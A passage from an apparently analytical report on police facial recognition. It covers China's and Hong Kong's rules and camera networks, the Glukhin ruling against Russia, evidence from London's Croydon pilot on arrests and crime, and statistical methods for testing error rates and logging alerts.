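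The measures do much less to limit the police. No article exempts the police by name, but other laws can override the duty to inform people. China's Personal Information Protection Law already lets state bodies skip that notice if it would impede their work. Other laws and regulations can also override the rules on storing faces. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that translated the measures, calls the exemption for research and training a loophole.

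The video regulations ban cameras in places such as hotel rooms, dormitories and public toilets, and require operators to record who views footage and why. State bodies can retrieve footage for law enforcement and emergencies if they follow other laws and take no more than they need. The regulations define a video system as one that collects, transmits, displays and stores images, and set no conditions for matching faces or tracking people across cameras.

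Under these rules, the police inspect cameras run by others, but no outside body inspects police cameras. *China; Regulations on the Management of the Public Security Video Imaging Information* (2025) reprints the text, which tells police forces to supervise their own staff. Anyone may report abuse. A higher police authority or another "relevant department" then orders a correction, and officers can face discipline or prosecution. The highest fine for operators is 20,000 yuan, about $2,760.

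China's government says on its website, gov.cn, that the video regulations are meant to protect public safety and personal privacy. Officials also said existing data laws lacked specific provisions for public video systems, Sixth Tone reports. Liu Xingliang, an expert adviser to the industry ministry, told state media that privacy protection would improve. This is plausible for hidden cameras and careless private operators, which the rules target directly.

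The facial recognition measures encourage organisations to verify people through national identity services, so that fewer companies store faces. That would reduce leaks from private databases but give the state a larger role in identity checks. In Biometric Update's *China toughens rules on private FRT while consolidating Beijing's digital rule*, the internet researcher Xiao Qiang criticises a unified state identity system because it can monitor and block users in real time.

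### Moscow and *Glukhin v. Russia*

Moscow introduced live facial recognition across much of its camera network in 2020. Officials say it helps police find criminals and missing people. For a 2023 investigation, Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 court cases and found that facial recognition had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. Police detained most of them in 2021, after anti-government demonstrations. Reuters found that after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, police also used the cameras to detain people before they could protest. Court files are much stronger evidence of use than contracts, but they omit people whom police released without charge or identified without saying how.

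Nikolay Glukhin's case reached the European Court of Human Rights. In August 2019 he travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure holding a banner. The figure depicted Konstantin Kotov, a protester facing prison. Police found pictures of Glukhin on the messaging service Telegram and arrested him in the metro a week later. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to give notice of a solo demonstration with a "quickly (de)assembled object".

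Glukhin said that police had used facial recognition first to identify him from the pictures and then to find him in the metro. He could not prove it, because Russian law did not require police to record such searches or show him the records. The government did not explicitly deny it or offer another explanation of how officers had identified him so quickly, and the court accepted his account.

On 4 July 2023, the court unanimously found that Russia had violated his rights to private life and freedom of expression. He had protested peacefully and endangered nobody, so the police had no pressing need for such an intrusive method. The court said that using facial recognition to identify and arrest peaceful protesters could discourage others from protesting. It did not rule out using the technology to fight serious crime, but said that live use required the strongest justification.

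The judgment gave Glukhin little practical protection. Russia had ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022, and a law passed that June barred its authorities from carrying out new judgments. The technology seems to have worked correctly in his case, and police used it to punish a peaceful protest.

### Hong Kong's cameras from November 2026

Hong Kong began using facial recognition on SmartView, its police camera network, on 16 November 2026. The network dates from 2024. By the end of 2025, police had installed about 5,000 cameras and connected about 6,000 more from other public bodies, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Development of the Territory-wide Closed-Circuit Television System under the “SmartView” programme* (2026). The government's funding paper, submitted in February, proposes about 60,000 cameras by 2028 and another 6,500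 by 2031.

The paper also proposes AI tools to "track and search for target persons and vehicles". It puts the one-off cost at HK$4.07 billion, of which HK$1.2 million (0.03%) is for training officers to use the system. The police wanted to choose a supplier directly, citing geopolitical and security risks. Outsiders would then lack the competing bids and published specifications that an open tender can produce.

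Hong Kong police describe two uses of facial recognition, according to *Facial recognition and mall cameras in Hong Kong's SmartView programme* (2026), a digest of local press reports. Officers can search stored footage from chosen cameras and times for a suspect's face. They can also ask for an alert when a particular person appears, such as a missing person with dementia. During a trial in October, police entered a photograph of a person in their eighties who had been reported missing, and found them within 90 minutes of that report.

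Noovo Info's *Hong Kong active la reconnaissance faciale par IA sur son réseau* (2026), an AFP story, describes Hong Kong's launch of facial recognition as covering the whole camera network. But a police superintendent had said that limited computing power would prevent the force from running the software on every camera at once. Most likely, officers can turn it on for any camera when they need it. Cameras in some shopping malls may join the network by the end of the year, and property owners can decide whether to put up a SmartView notice beside those cameras.

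Hong Kong police keep footage for up to 31 days and facial recognition data for up to 180 days. After the footage is deleted, officers can still use the data to find when and on which camera a person appeared. When the press digest's Chinese edition, *香港銳眼計劃的臉部辨識與商場鏡頭接入* (2026), went online, the police had not made clear whether this data covers everyone who passes a camera or only people they have searched for. Covering everyone would let police reconstruct up to six months of movements for someone who was not a suspect at the time, a much greater intrusion than keeping data only on people they had searched for.

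The stated safeguards are mostly internal. Only a small number of trained officers can use facial recognition, according to Zhao's article in the state newspaper *Global Times*, *Hong Kong’s AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security* (2026). The Hong Kong police log every use and say officers check each result by other means before acting. *Hong Kong police to enable AI facial recognition on CCTV network* (The Star, 2026) reports that an inspector or more senior officer must authorise the use. None of these steps requires a judge's approval.

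The Hong Kong police say automation saves officers from watching hours of footage. Senior Superintendent Leung Ming-leung compared it to adding "thousands of eyes" in The Standard's *Police to add AI facial recognition to Smart View CCTV system* (2026). Police commissioner Joe Chow called it a guarantee for law-abiding citizens and credited the network with helping to solve nearly 2,200 cases. Almost all of those cases predate facial recognition, so they aren't evidence that it works. Chow also confirmed in The Standard's *Facial recognition could come to HK's CCTV network* that he wants coverage as dense as in mainland cities.

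Critics worry that the police could use the network for other purposes. The Hong Kong Police Force's *SmartView* page lists national security as the network's first purpose, ahead of preventing and detecting crime. Beijing imposed a national security law on the city in 2020, after the mass pro-democracy protests of 2019, and Hong Kong added its own in 2024. Eric Lai, a legal scholar at Georgetown University, told AFP that independent watchdogs had not effectively overseen the police and that the city had no clear rules on police use of AI (Jamaica Observer (2025)). The mainland's facial recognition measures don't apply in Hong Kong.

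The privacy commissioner, an independent statutory officer, would normally be the main outside check. In October 2025 the commissioner's office declined to say whether the police had consulted it about the expansion. In November 2026 an officer said the commissioner had found "absolutely no problem" with connecting the malls, but by 8 November the office had not published its reasons. The office's October 2025 guidance calls for strong justification before anyone uses cameras to identify and track people.

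Almost all information about facial recognition in Hong Kong still comes from plans and police statements. The main observed use is a search for a missing person, which few people would object to. The system has been operating for only a few weeks, which is too short to show whether police will also use it to identify people at a demonstration.

### Effects on protest and everyday behaviour

Economists have tested whether facial recognition reduces unrest in China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman combined news records of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with data on government contracts. Local police bought more facial recognition after unrest in their area, so simply comparing unrest in places with more and less of the technology would be misleading.

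The economists dealt with this by using the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest and which the police can't control. They found that weather favourable to protest led to less unrest in places that had already bought more facial recognition. This suggests that the technology suppressed protest, or that something that came with it did, perhaps extra officers or closer monitoring of phones. The study could count only unrest that appeared in the news.

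*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2021) compared Chinese counties before and after they introduced digital surveillance systems. Counties with the systems spent more on public security and arrested more political activists, but provided fewer public goods. Xu argues that a government that can identify its opponents has less reason to win over the whole population. The systems were mainly police databases, so the result is only indirect evidence about cameras. It also depends on the assumption that the counties would otherwise have followed similar trends.

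*The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (Murray, Fussey and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with people such as activists and journalists in Uganda and Zimbabwe. Some avoided meetings or stopped speaking openly because they believed the state was watching them, while others continued despite the risk. Interviews can show how people change their behaviour, but not how many do so. The researchers also chose people with reason to fear surveillance, so their answers may not represent the general public.

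Cameras don't prevent all protest, but they can help police find and punish participants afterwards. In November 2022, crowds gathered in several Chinese cities to oppose the government's Covid restrictions, and police later traced some participants through their phones and faces. In Hong Kong in 2019, protesters wore masks and cut down "smart" lampposts that they feared could identify them, although the government denied that the lampposts had facial recognition. Hong Kong police now mount SmartView cameras on smart lampposts.

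### When better accuracy does more harm

Suppose 1,000 people attend a peaceful but banned protest, and police search the footage to arrest them. An older system correctly identifies 600 and wrongly names 50 people who weren't there. A newer one identifies 950 and wrongly names five. The newer system is better in every respect on a standard accuracy test. It wrongly names 45 fewer people but exposes 350 more protesters to arrest, so 305 more people overall are at risk of punishment.

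If police were looking for a kidnapper or a lost child, better accuracy would help them find the right person and avoid stopping others unnecessarily. But the same cameras and software can also be used to track protesters and minorities, so we can't tell from an accuracy test whether an upgrade will make people safer.

Errors still do harm in a repressive system, because someone the software mistakes for a dissident may have no independent court to appeal to and no way to examine the match. But fixing the errors would not have helped Glukhin, and a more accurate ethnicity classifier in Sanmenxia would have identified more Uyghurs.

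If the system immediately deletes data on passers-by, officers can't later search six months of movements for everyone who visited an opposition party's office. Requiring an independent judge to approve a search means an officer has to give a reason to someone outside the police. These limits protect people only while the government obeys them, and it could later use a network built for finding missing people to search for protesters without adding cameras.

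## Evidence on arrests and crime

Police forces defend live facial recognition mainly by citing the number of arrests they make with it, and sometimes by citing a fall in crime. The Metropolitan Police claims both for its pilot in Croydon, south London, and now uses the pilot to justify installing fixed cameras elsewhere in London.

### The Croydon pilot

From October 2025 to March 2026, the Metropolitan Police mounted live facial recognition cameras on lampposts and other street furniture at both ends of Croydon's high street. Staff monitored the cameras remotely and switched them on only when officers were in the street to respond. The force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports 173 arrests in 24 operations. Crime in the area was 10.5% lower than in the same months a year earlier, and offences linked to violence against women and girls were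 21% lower.

At one arrest every 35 minutes, the cameras were on for about 101 hours, little more than 2% of the six months. They could still have reduced crime at other times, either because the arrests took active offenders off the street or because people stayed away, not knowing when the cameras were on.

As a hypothetical example, if the area had 3,000 crimes in the earlier period, a 10.5% fall would mean 315 fewer. If half of the 173 people stayed in custody for an average of three months of the pilot, each would otherwise have had to commit between three and four crimes in the area during those months for their detention to explain the whole fall. That is plausible for a prolific shoplifter, but much less so for someone wanted over a missed court date. Also, 39% of the offences linked to the arrests took place outside Croydon.

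### What a before-and-after comparison cannot show

Crime in Croydon might have fallen without the cameras. In American cities, reported larceny fell by 11% and reported shoplifting by 10% between 2024 and 2025, according to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Crime Trends in U.S. Cities* (2026). Those cities are a poor comparison for Croydon, but the figures show that changes of this size can happen across many places at once.

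The force picked Croydon partly because it was a crime hotspot, and crime tends to fall anyway in places picked after an unusually bad period. The force plans to move its new cameras as hotspots shift, which would make it even harder to tell how much of any fall the cameras caused.

The operations also put more police on the high street. The Niskanen Center's *Washington DC crime decline and its lessons for American policing* estimates that about 2,000 National Guard personnel sent to the city in August 2025 cut opportunistic property crime by 24% over six months but had no measurable effect on violent crime. That deployment was far larger than Croydon's, but it shows that visible uniformed personnel can reduce some crime without cameras.

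The comparison could understate how effective the cameras were. The Metropolitan Police's *100 arrests following new Live Facial Recognition pilot in Croydon*, from January 2026, reports 249 facial recognition arrests in Croydon since the start of 2024. Only about 100 came from the pilot, so police vans had probably been scanning faces there during the earlier winter too. If the vans had already reduced crime, the comparison would leave out that part of the benefit.

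Control areas would account for the general trend in crime. Researchers would choose similar town centres without the cameras, check that crime there had moved in step with Croydon's for several years, and compare the changes. If crime fell by a hypothetical 8% in the control areas, the estimate for Croydon would be 0.895 ÷ 0.92 = 0.973, a fall of 2.7%.

| Change in control areas | Estimated effect in Croydon |
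|---|---|
| 12% fall | 1.7% rise |
| 8% fall | 2.7% fall |
| No change | 10.5% fall |
| 3% rise | 13.1% fall |

Researchers would also need crime figures for the surrounding streets, because shoplifters who avoid the high street may steal half a mile away. Crime could fall there too if offenders don't know exactly where the cameras are. A longer follow-up would show whether the effect lasts once people learn that the cameras are usually off.

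The force gave percentages but not the number of offences, so it is hard to judge whether the changes were due to chance. If 100 offences against women and girls fell to 79, random variation alone would produce a change that large about 12% of the time, but a fall from 1,000 to 790 would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

In January the Metropolitan Police said the pilot had "helped drive down crime" and promised an evaluation in the coming months. In June it announced the expansion in *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*, which repeats the Croydon figures and cites no evaluation.

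### Alerts, arrests, charges and convictions

Most alerts do not end in an arrest. In 22 deployments in 2026, Essex Police received 173 alerts, intervened 143 times and arrested 57 people, or about one arrest for every three alerts, according to ID Tech Wire's *Essex Police reports 57 arrests after live facial recognition evaluation* (2026).

*The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026) reports that police in London arrested 1,130 people after alerts in 2025 and stopped another 925 without taking further action. Garbett, a Green Party member of the London Assembly who wants the force to stop using the technology, treats the 925 stops as a burden on the people stopped. The police may regard some of them as useful checks on people under court orders. The Home Office reports that police stopped 86 registered sex offenders at the 2026 Notting Hill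 Carnival and arrested seven. The value of the other 79 stops depends on whether a check in the street makes someone more likely to obey an order, which the arrest figures don't measure.

Of the 249 people arrested in Croydon, police had charged or cautioned 193 (78%) by January 2026. This is not a conviction rate, since a caution is a formal warning to someone who admits an offence. It is also an imperfect measure of the quality of the arrests, because someone wanted for missing a trial already faces a charge, and police can return a prisoner released on licence to jail without a new charge.

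The Metropolitan Police publicises individual sentences but gives no total for convictions. Arrests dominate the publicity partly because court cases take time. In March 2025, cameras in Woolwich picked out a man wanted for aggravated burglary, who received a suspended sentence in April 2026. The force says he had been wanted for over a year, but by its own dates the burglary took place less than three months before his arrest.

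### Arrests that would have happened anyway

The police case for facial recognition is strongest when an alert reveals an offence that nobody knew about. In January 2025 officers in Denmark Hill, south London, stopped a 73-year-old registered sex offender after an alert and found him with a six-year-old girl, in breach of a court order. In Croydon in February 2026, an alert led officers to another registered offender, who was communicating with a child and had indecent images of children on his phone. Each man received two years in prison. Their supervising officers might have discovered the breaches later, but a child could have been harmed by then.

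The force also emphasises people who had avoided arrest for a long time. Its lead example from Croydon is a 36-year-old woman wanted for more than 20 years for failing to appear in court over an assault in 2004. Ordinary policing had not found her, so it is fair to credit the cameras with the arrest. But Garbett points out that she was probably about 15 at the time of the assault, and doubts that the public would think such a case justifies scanning everyone's face.

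In the case of a man wanted over a rape in Croydon in November 2025, the offence was very serious, but police were presumably already looking for him and might soon have arrested him without facial recognition. The benefit would then be the days or weeks he spent in custody instead of at large, which could still be substantial.

If 40% of the 173 people would have been arrested within six months anyway, the cameras produced about 104 additional arrests over that period and brought the other 69 forward. Police could measure the real share by leaving a random half of a group of people wanted for minor offences off the watchlists for three months, then comparing the two halves' arrest rates. They could keep everyone suspected of a serious offence on the watchlists, but the result would then apply only to minor cases.

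### Officer hours and cost per arrest

The rate of one arrest every 35 minutes is based on the time the cameras were on, not the time officers worked. If ten officers attended each operation, each arrest took an average of nearly six officer hours on the street, or nearly 12 with 20 officers. Preparing watchlists and taking people into custody would add to those hours. The force says live facial recognition finds people much faster than door-to-door enquiries, but a fair comparison would need the officer hours for both methods.

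Garbett has tried to obtain figures for those hours. The Mayor of London replied that the force does not record the hours or collate specific costs, because it uses facial recognition to support wider operations. She was also told that nobody had submitted a business case. In 2023 the force estimated that it had spent £500,000 on software and equipment, excluding staff costs. Without figures for staff hours and costs, the force's claim that the technology makes officers more productive cannot be checked.

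British Transport Police has been more open about costs. *Six-Month Trial of Live Facial Recognition in London Railway Stations* (McKay, 2026) reports that its railway trial cost about £321,000 for 18 deployments between February and July 2026, or about £17,800 per deployment. At that price per deployment, Croydon's arrests would have cost roughly £2,500 each, though the railway figure may include start-up costs. McKay also reports nearly 100 hours of officers' time. That is five or six hours per deployment, which looks more like the time the cameras ran than the combined hours of everyone on duty.

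### Deployments with few or no arrests

The railway trial produced no arrests from alerts, so it has no cost per arrest at all. Results elsewhere vary widely.

| Deployments | Number | Arrests | Arrests per deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croydon pilot, 2025–26 | 24 | 173 | 7.2 |
| All of London, 2025 | 231 | 1,130 | 4.9 |
| Essex, 2026 | 22 | 57 | 2.6 |
| Holyhead port, November 2025 | 8 | at most 1 | 0.1 |
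| British Transport Police, February to July 2026 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The Holyhead result comes from Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*, which lists two interventions and one "arrest or disposal". Low yields date back to at least 2018, when the Metropolitan Police made no arrests in a trial in Stratford, east London (Dearden, 2018, *Facial recognition trial in London results in zero arrests, Metropolitan Police confirm*). The software has improved greatly since then, but it can only lead to arrests if people on the watchlist pass the cameras.

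British Transport Police told reporters that its officers had made other arrests during the deployments, for offences such as assault, theft and carrying a weapon. It did not credit these arrests to facial recognition, because no alert had led to them. It would help if other forces made the same distinction, since officers in a busy station will arrest some people whether or not facial recognition is in use.

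Fraser Sampson, a former UK biometrics commissioner who now works for the facial recognition company Facewatch, thought the railway trial had not been very fruitful, because police succeed by catching the people on their list, whereas a shop succeeds when the people on its list stay out. The cameras could have kept wanted people away, but a lack of alerts is weak evidence of that. If a force counts many arrests as success and no arrests as deterrence, no result could count against the cameras. Better evidence of deterrence would be a fall in crime at the stations compared with similar stations outside the trial.

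Transport for London supports extending the trial partly to find men who harass women and girls on the Underground. The cameras can find only men whom the police have already identified and photographed.

### Studies of crime across cities

The broadest study of police facial recognition and crime, *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025), covers 268 cities from 1997 to 2020. It uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in crime after a city adopts the technology with the change in cities that have not adopted it. Adoption was followed by lower rates of homicide and other serious violence, with no increase in racial disparities in arrests for violent offences. Cities that adopted the technology earlier saw larger reductions.

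This is better evidence than a single before-and-after figure, but it is of little use for judging live cameras, because American police in those years mostly searched stored photographs to identify suspects. Cities that bought the software may also have bought other technology or hired analysts at about the same time. The standard version of the method partly compares late adopters with cities that already have the technology, which can distort the result if the effect grows over time, as the larger reductions among early adopters suggest it might. *Facing the Facts* (Taliaferro, 2025), a student thesis on the same question, includes a newer method designed to avoid that problem and discusses why its results might not be statistically significant.

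In another student thesis, Gao compared Chicago with Milwaukee and found no correlation between facial recognition and seven of the crime types examined, including homicide, robbery and assault. A comparison of only two cities can't rule out that some other change in Chicago hid an effect.

Johnson, Johnson and McCurdy (2022) compared 1,136 American cities in 2016, using statistical weighting to make cities with and without facial recognition as similar as possible. Police use of the technology was associated with higher arrest rates for Black people, lower rates for White people and a wider gap between them. This does not directly contradict the 268-city study, which looked only at arrests for violent offences. Data from a single year can't show whether the gap was already wider before those cities adopted the technology.

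Ordinary cameras have been studied for longer. *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019), a review, found about 13% less crime in areas with cameras than in comparison areas. The effect was largest in car parks, and cameras worked better when staff actively monitored them or when they were used alongside other measures. A fall of 10.5% in Croydon is therefore plausible for a camera scheme, but the review does not show that facial recognition adds anything to ordinary cameras and patrols.

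The natural measure for retrospective searches is the share of crimes that police solve. Connealy, Arietti and colleagues (2025) point out that most research on cameras has measured crime prevention instead. Their study uses matched comparisons to test how cameras and gunshot detectors affect investigations of shootings. Researchers could test facial recognition the same way by comparing similar cases with and without a usable picture of the suspect's face.

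British evaluations of live facial recognition have mostly tested accuracy. South Wales Police ran 69 trial deployments between 2017 and 2020, but the Cardiff University researchers who evaluated them could not quantify any impact, according to a study by Yeung and Li that Computer Weekly reported. Yeung and Li also criticise the National Physical Laboratory for stating in 2019 that London's early trials indicated the technology would make the city safer, without explaining how it reached that conclusion. They argue in the University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a ‘Wild West’ with inadequate safeguards* that the London deployments were really police operations, because they targeted wanted people and had real consequences for those arrested.

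The Metropolitan Police commissioner, Mark Rowley, has since named facial recognition among the reasons why London had only 97 murders in 2025, its lowest rate per person on record, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. But the Council on Criminal Justice expected the American homicide rate for the same year to be the lowest since 1900, a decline that London's cameras didn't cause. An arrest may well have prevented a particular murder, but we can't tell that from a citywide total.

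The force could test its claims as it installs more cameras. It planned to have them in the West End and Soho by December 2026 and to speed up the rollout across London from 2027. If it listed 80 suitable areas and randomly chose 40 to get cameras first, the other 40 would be a fair comparison group. Sending the same number of extra officers to both groups would separate the effect of the cameras from that of the patrols. If crime trends typically differ by ten percentage points between areas, this test would measure the average effect to within about four points. With only ten areas in each group, the margin would be about nine points, and an effect as large as Croydon's reported fall would be barely distinguishable from no effect.

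## Testing and securing a system

Randomly choosing which areas get cameras first could show whether the cameras reduce crime. Before switching any of them on, a police force also needs to know how often, on its own streets, the system will flag the wrong people or miss people it should flag, and whether outsiders could break into the system.

### Setting a limit before testing

Testing starts with the system's purpose, which determines how many errors a force can tolerate. Suppose a force plans to scan 20,000 people a day to find suspects in violent crimes, and will accept one false alert every ten days. Its limit is one false alert per 200,000 passers-by. The College of Policing's guide figure of one in 1,000 would allow 20 false alerts a day.

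The force also needs limits for misses and for each demographic group. If it sets them after seeing the results, it may choose limits the system has already met.

ISO/IEC 9868 (2025), an international standard, covers systems that identify people who do not actively present themselves to a camera. The supplier must document the system's purpose, limitations and accuracy, and how it judged the system fit for each use. The buyer must assess the risks of its own use, maintain security controls and check that operators are competent. A system conforms only if both fulfil these duties.

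In standard 19795-1, ISO/IEC (2021) defines three types of test. A technology evaluation runs stored images through an algorithm. A scenario evaluation tests the whole system with recruited people in a simulated setting, and an operational evaluation tests it at a real site with the people who normally pass through it. To conform, testers must follow the standard's requirements for planning, data collection, analysis, record keeping and reporting.

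Three companion standards add detail:

- 19795-2 (ISO/IEC (2007)) requires a full description of a test's aims, setting, population and procedures.
- 19795-6 (ISO/IEC (2012)) covers operational tests and the data that a working system may keep for monitoring.
- 19795-10 (ISO/IEC (2024)) sets requirements for estimating and reporting differences between demographic groups.

The 19795 standards govern how to measure errors, not how many are acceptable. They are also voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

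### Testing the algorithm and the site

The National Physical Laboratory followed two of these standards when it tested Corsight's software on video from real deployments. Each volunteer had worn a badge with a barcode, which was scanned after each of about ten walks past the cameras. The laboratory needed this log of scans to count the walks that the software missed.

The laboratory then ran the video through the software twice, once with the volunteers' photographs on the watchlist to measure misses, and once without them to measure false matches. It used a very low threshold so that it could calculate results for every higher threshold without running the video again.

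A volunteer might already have a custody photograph in the database. A match to that photograph would be correct, but it would count as a false positive in the test. In the earlier NEC test, Mansfield checked six suspiciously high scores and removed four people from the database for this reason.

The volunteers were not on the police's own watchlist that day, because their alerts would have interrupted the operation. Replaying the video later avoided these interruptions, but it could not test whether officers received alerts in time or how they responded. Compressing the saved video may also have made the software less accurate than it was live. A Blue Watchlist test during a live deployment can cover some of what the replay could not test.

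Conditions on site matter as much as the choice of volunteers. All five recording days were bright and sunny, so the tests provide no evidence about rain or winter evenings. Even in similar weather, the share of listed people that Corsight's software found ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% at Piccadilly Circus. In the Cambridge test in Chelmsford, the software found only about half of the listed people.

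### How many passes a claim needs

A test without any false alerts does not show that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alerts in n independent passes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a system makes no errors in N independent trials, the "rule of 3" puts the upper limit on its error rate at about 3/N, with 95% confidence. The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded. Slides from NIST (2015) describe the rule as satisfactory for 30 or more trials. For 99% confidence, 4.6 replaces the 3.

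The table applies the rule to a whole population and to a group that makes up 5% of it.

| Passes, all without a false alert | Upper bound for everyone | Passes by the 5% group | Upper bound for that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 150 | 1 in 50 |
| 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 600,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 12 million | 1 in 4 million | 600,000 | 1 in 200,000 |

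A force that tests a cross-section of the public therefore needs 20 times as many passes to support the same claim about the smaller group. Recruiting more people from that group is much cheaper. About 28% of the National Physical Laboratory's volunteers were Black, compared with 4% of the population.

Requiring a test with no false alerts would also reject some good systems. Suppose the limit is one false alert in 1,000 passes and a system's true rate is one in 10,000. The system would produce at least one false alert in 3,000 passes, and so fail, about 26% of the time. If the force allows one false alert, it needs about 4,750 passes to support the same claim, but it would wrongly reject this system only about 8% of the time.

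The rule of 3 assumes that passes are independent, but a lookalike who passes the camera ten times may set off an alert on most of those passes. In the Corsight test, ten people caused all 21 false alerts at a threshold of 50.

At a threshold of 63, the system produced no false alerts in 3,988 passes by 401 people. The table below shows what we can conclude from this for a watchlist of 18,000, a tenth of the size used in the test, assuming that false alerts fall in proportion to the size of the list.

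| People tested | Upper bound if every pass is independent | Upper bound if each person counts once |
|---|---|---|
| All 401 volunteers | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 1,300 |
| The 60 Black women | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200 |

The correct value is between those in the last two columns. The test therefore can't establish that Black women's risk of a false alert at this threshold is below the College of Policing's one in 1,000, even though none of them caused one.

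Statistical extrapolation can reduce the amount of test data needed. *Biometric performance estimation methodologies using statistical models*, iTeh Standards' summary of ISO/IEC 5152, describes methods that fit a curve to the highest similarity scores between different people and extend it to higher, rarer scores. In the Corsight test, raising the threshold by 3.5 points roughly halved the false positive rate. Extending that pattern from a threshold of 55 to 63 gives an estimate of about one false alert in 28,000 passes for a watchlist of 18,000.

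This estimate depends on the pattern continuing, and close relatives may not fit it. In Mansfield's searches with still photographs, one pair of identical twins scored between 0.7 and 0.8 against each other, while no other pair of different people scored above 0.653. Police often put people on a watchlist because they live nearby, and their brothers and sisters may live nearby too.

When a test does produce errors, testers can use the "rule of 30", which the German standards body DIN lists with the rule of 3 in the contents of 19795-1. With 30 errors, testers can be 90% confident that the true rate is within about 30% of the measured one. At London's 2026 rate, a test would need about 8.2 million faces to produce 30 false alerts. NIST warns against testing until the thirtieth error, because testers then can't know the size of the test in advance.

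### Approval, monitoring and retesting

Whoever approves a system should be independent of the supplier and the project team, and should check that the evidence covers the version the police will use. Essex Police (2026) includes NIST and US Department of Homeland Security results from July 2022 in its evidence. The supplier had provided these results during procurement, and they were more than three years old by the time of the assessment. Essex Police also lists accreditation under ISO 42001. That standard covers how an organisation manages AI, so the accreditation is not evidence of a low error rate.

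Testing often comes too late. The Police National Database has offered face searches since 2013, but the government commissioned independent testing of its algorithm only in winter 2023, according to the *Summary*. The National Physical Laboratory tested the replacement algorithm before police began using it, and the Home Office said the results would inform its settings and operator training.

Once a system is running, a police force can compare its false alerts with the number it expected. If it expected one every two months, three or more in a single month would happen by chance only about 1.4% of the time, which is a good reason to pause and investigate. Essex Police reviewed a deployment after a false alert on 19 October 2024. A review like this can find the cause of one error, such as a poor photograph, but a force needs a running count to notice that errors have become more common.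 Having volunteers walk past the cameras regularly would reveal a rise in misses.

Some changes require more testing than others.

| Change | What it can affect | Test to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Software version | Every score, so the old threshold may no longer be right | Replay saved video, then use volunteers on site |
| Camera, lens or position | Image quality, and so both kinds of error | Use volunteers on site |
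| Threshold | The balance between misses and false alerts | Recalculate from saved scores |
| Watchlist | The number of false alerts and who is affected | Replay saved video against the new list |

Police often rebuild their watchlists every day and can't run a full test each morning. They could instead test and approve the system for watchlists within a set limit, such as up to 20,000 custody photographs, and test again before using a longer list or adding a new kind of image, such as CCTV stills.

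Testers can reuse saved video to retest systems cheaply and compare products fairly. But a supplier that obtained the video could tune its software to do well on it, so the testers need to keep it secret.

### Testing event detectors

Testers need long, unedited recordings to measure how often an event detector will raise an alarm during an ordinary week, because short clips can't show this. The recordings need to come from the cameras the city will use and include nights, storms, deliveries and cleaning.

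The useful measure is false alarms per camera-hour. At the Cannes film festival, the rate was about seven.

The rule of 3 also applies to false alarms, if they occur independently. A hundred camera-hours without a false alarm show only that the rate is probably below 0.03 per hour. The Comité d'évaluation reports that the SNCF has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen video operators. At 0.03 false alarms per camera per hour, the network would produce 2,100 every hour. To show that the rate is probably below one false alarm per camera per month, the SNCF would need about 2,160 camera-hours without any. It should also spread those hours over many cameras, because 90 days of video from one quiet corridor would be poor evidence of the rate in a busy concourse.

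Long recordings rarely contain enough real falls, fires or weapons to measure misses, so testers have to stage them. Even if the software detects all 30 falls in a staged test, it could still miss up to about 10% of similar falls. The falls should vary in distance, lighting and crowding, and the people watching the alerts shouldn't know when to expect them. Testers should tell emergency services beforehand, so that a test with a replica gun does not bring armed officers.

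Staged events can be easier to detect than real ones, since an actor may fall in full view of the camera. As a partial check, testers can also have people watch a random sample of ordinary footage without seeing the alerts. The French committee found that results during set-up differed from those in real conditions, so the final test should use settings that the supplier can no longer adjust.

### What an investigator needs to reconstruct an alert

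Suppose officers stop a man after an alert, and he complains that he looks nothing like the person they wanted. The log records a match score of 0.62 and a threshold of 0.60, but the force had approved a threshold of 0.64. An investigator can then tell that someone changed the threshold and that the system would not have sent the alert at the approved setting. Without the logged score and threshold, the investigator could mistake the error for a chance false match.

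ISO/IEC 9868 covers automatic logging while a system is running. The National Physical Laboratory's test files are a useful starting point for deciding what to log, although an investigator of a real alert needs more than they contain. For each appearance, the files recorded the time, the video, the watchlists, the best match, its score and both face images.

| Logged item | What an investigator can check |
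|---|---|
| Camera, time and face image | Whether the picture was good enough to compare |
| Software version and settings | Whether the system had passed its tests in that form |
| Score and threshold | Whether the system should have sent an alert |
| Watchlist photograph, source record and reason for listing | Whether the police still had grounds to look for that person |
| Reviewer, decision and time taken | Whether someone compared the faces properly |
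| Officer's action and outcome | What happened to the person, and whether the match was right |

The log should include alerts that staff rejected, because otherwise nobody can measure how often the human check works. For a retrospective search, it should also include the exact probe image and the whole candidate list in its original order. In Fargo, the detectives could have seen from such a record that the search had used a portrait from a fake identity card rather than the bank's surveillance pictures.

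A false alert can also harm the person on the watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory points out that the alert may wrongly record that person as having been near the camera. The police therefore have to mark the sighting as false in the log and everywhere they have copied it.

### Keeping evidence without keeping everyone's face

For most passers-by, keeping a detailed log conflicts little with the duty to delete the data of people who do not match. The force needs to record only the number of faces scanned, by camera and hour, and can delete the images and templates at once. It then cannot look back for people the system missed, but it can measure misses in tests with consenting volunteers, without storing a crowd's faces.

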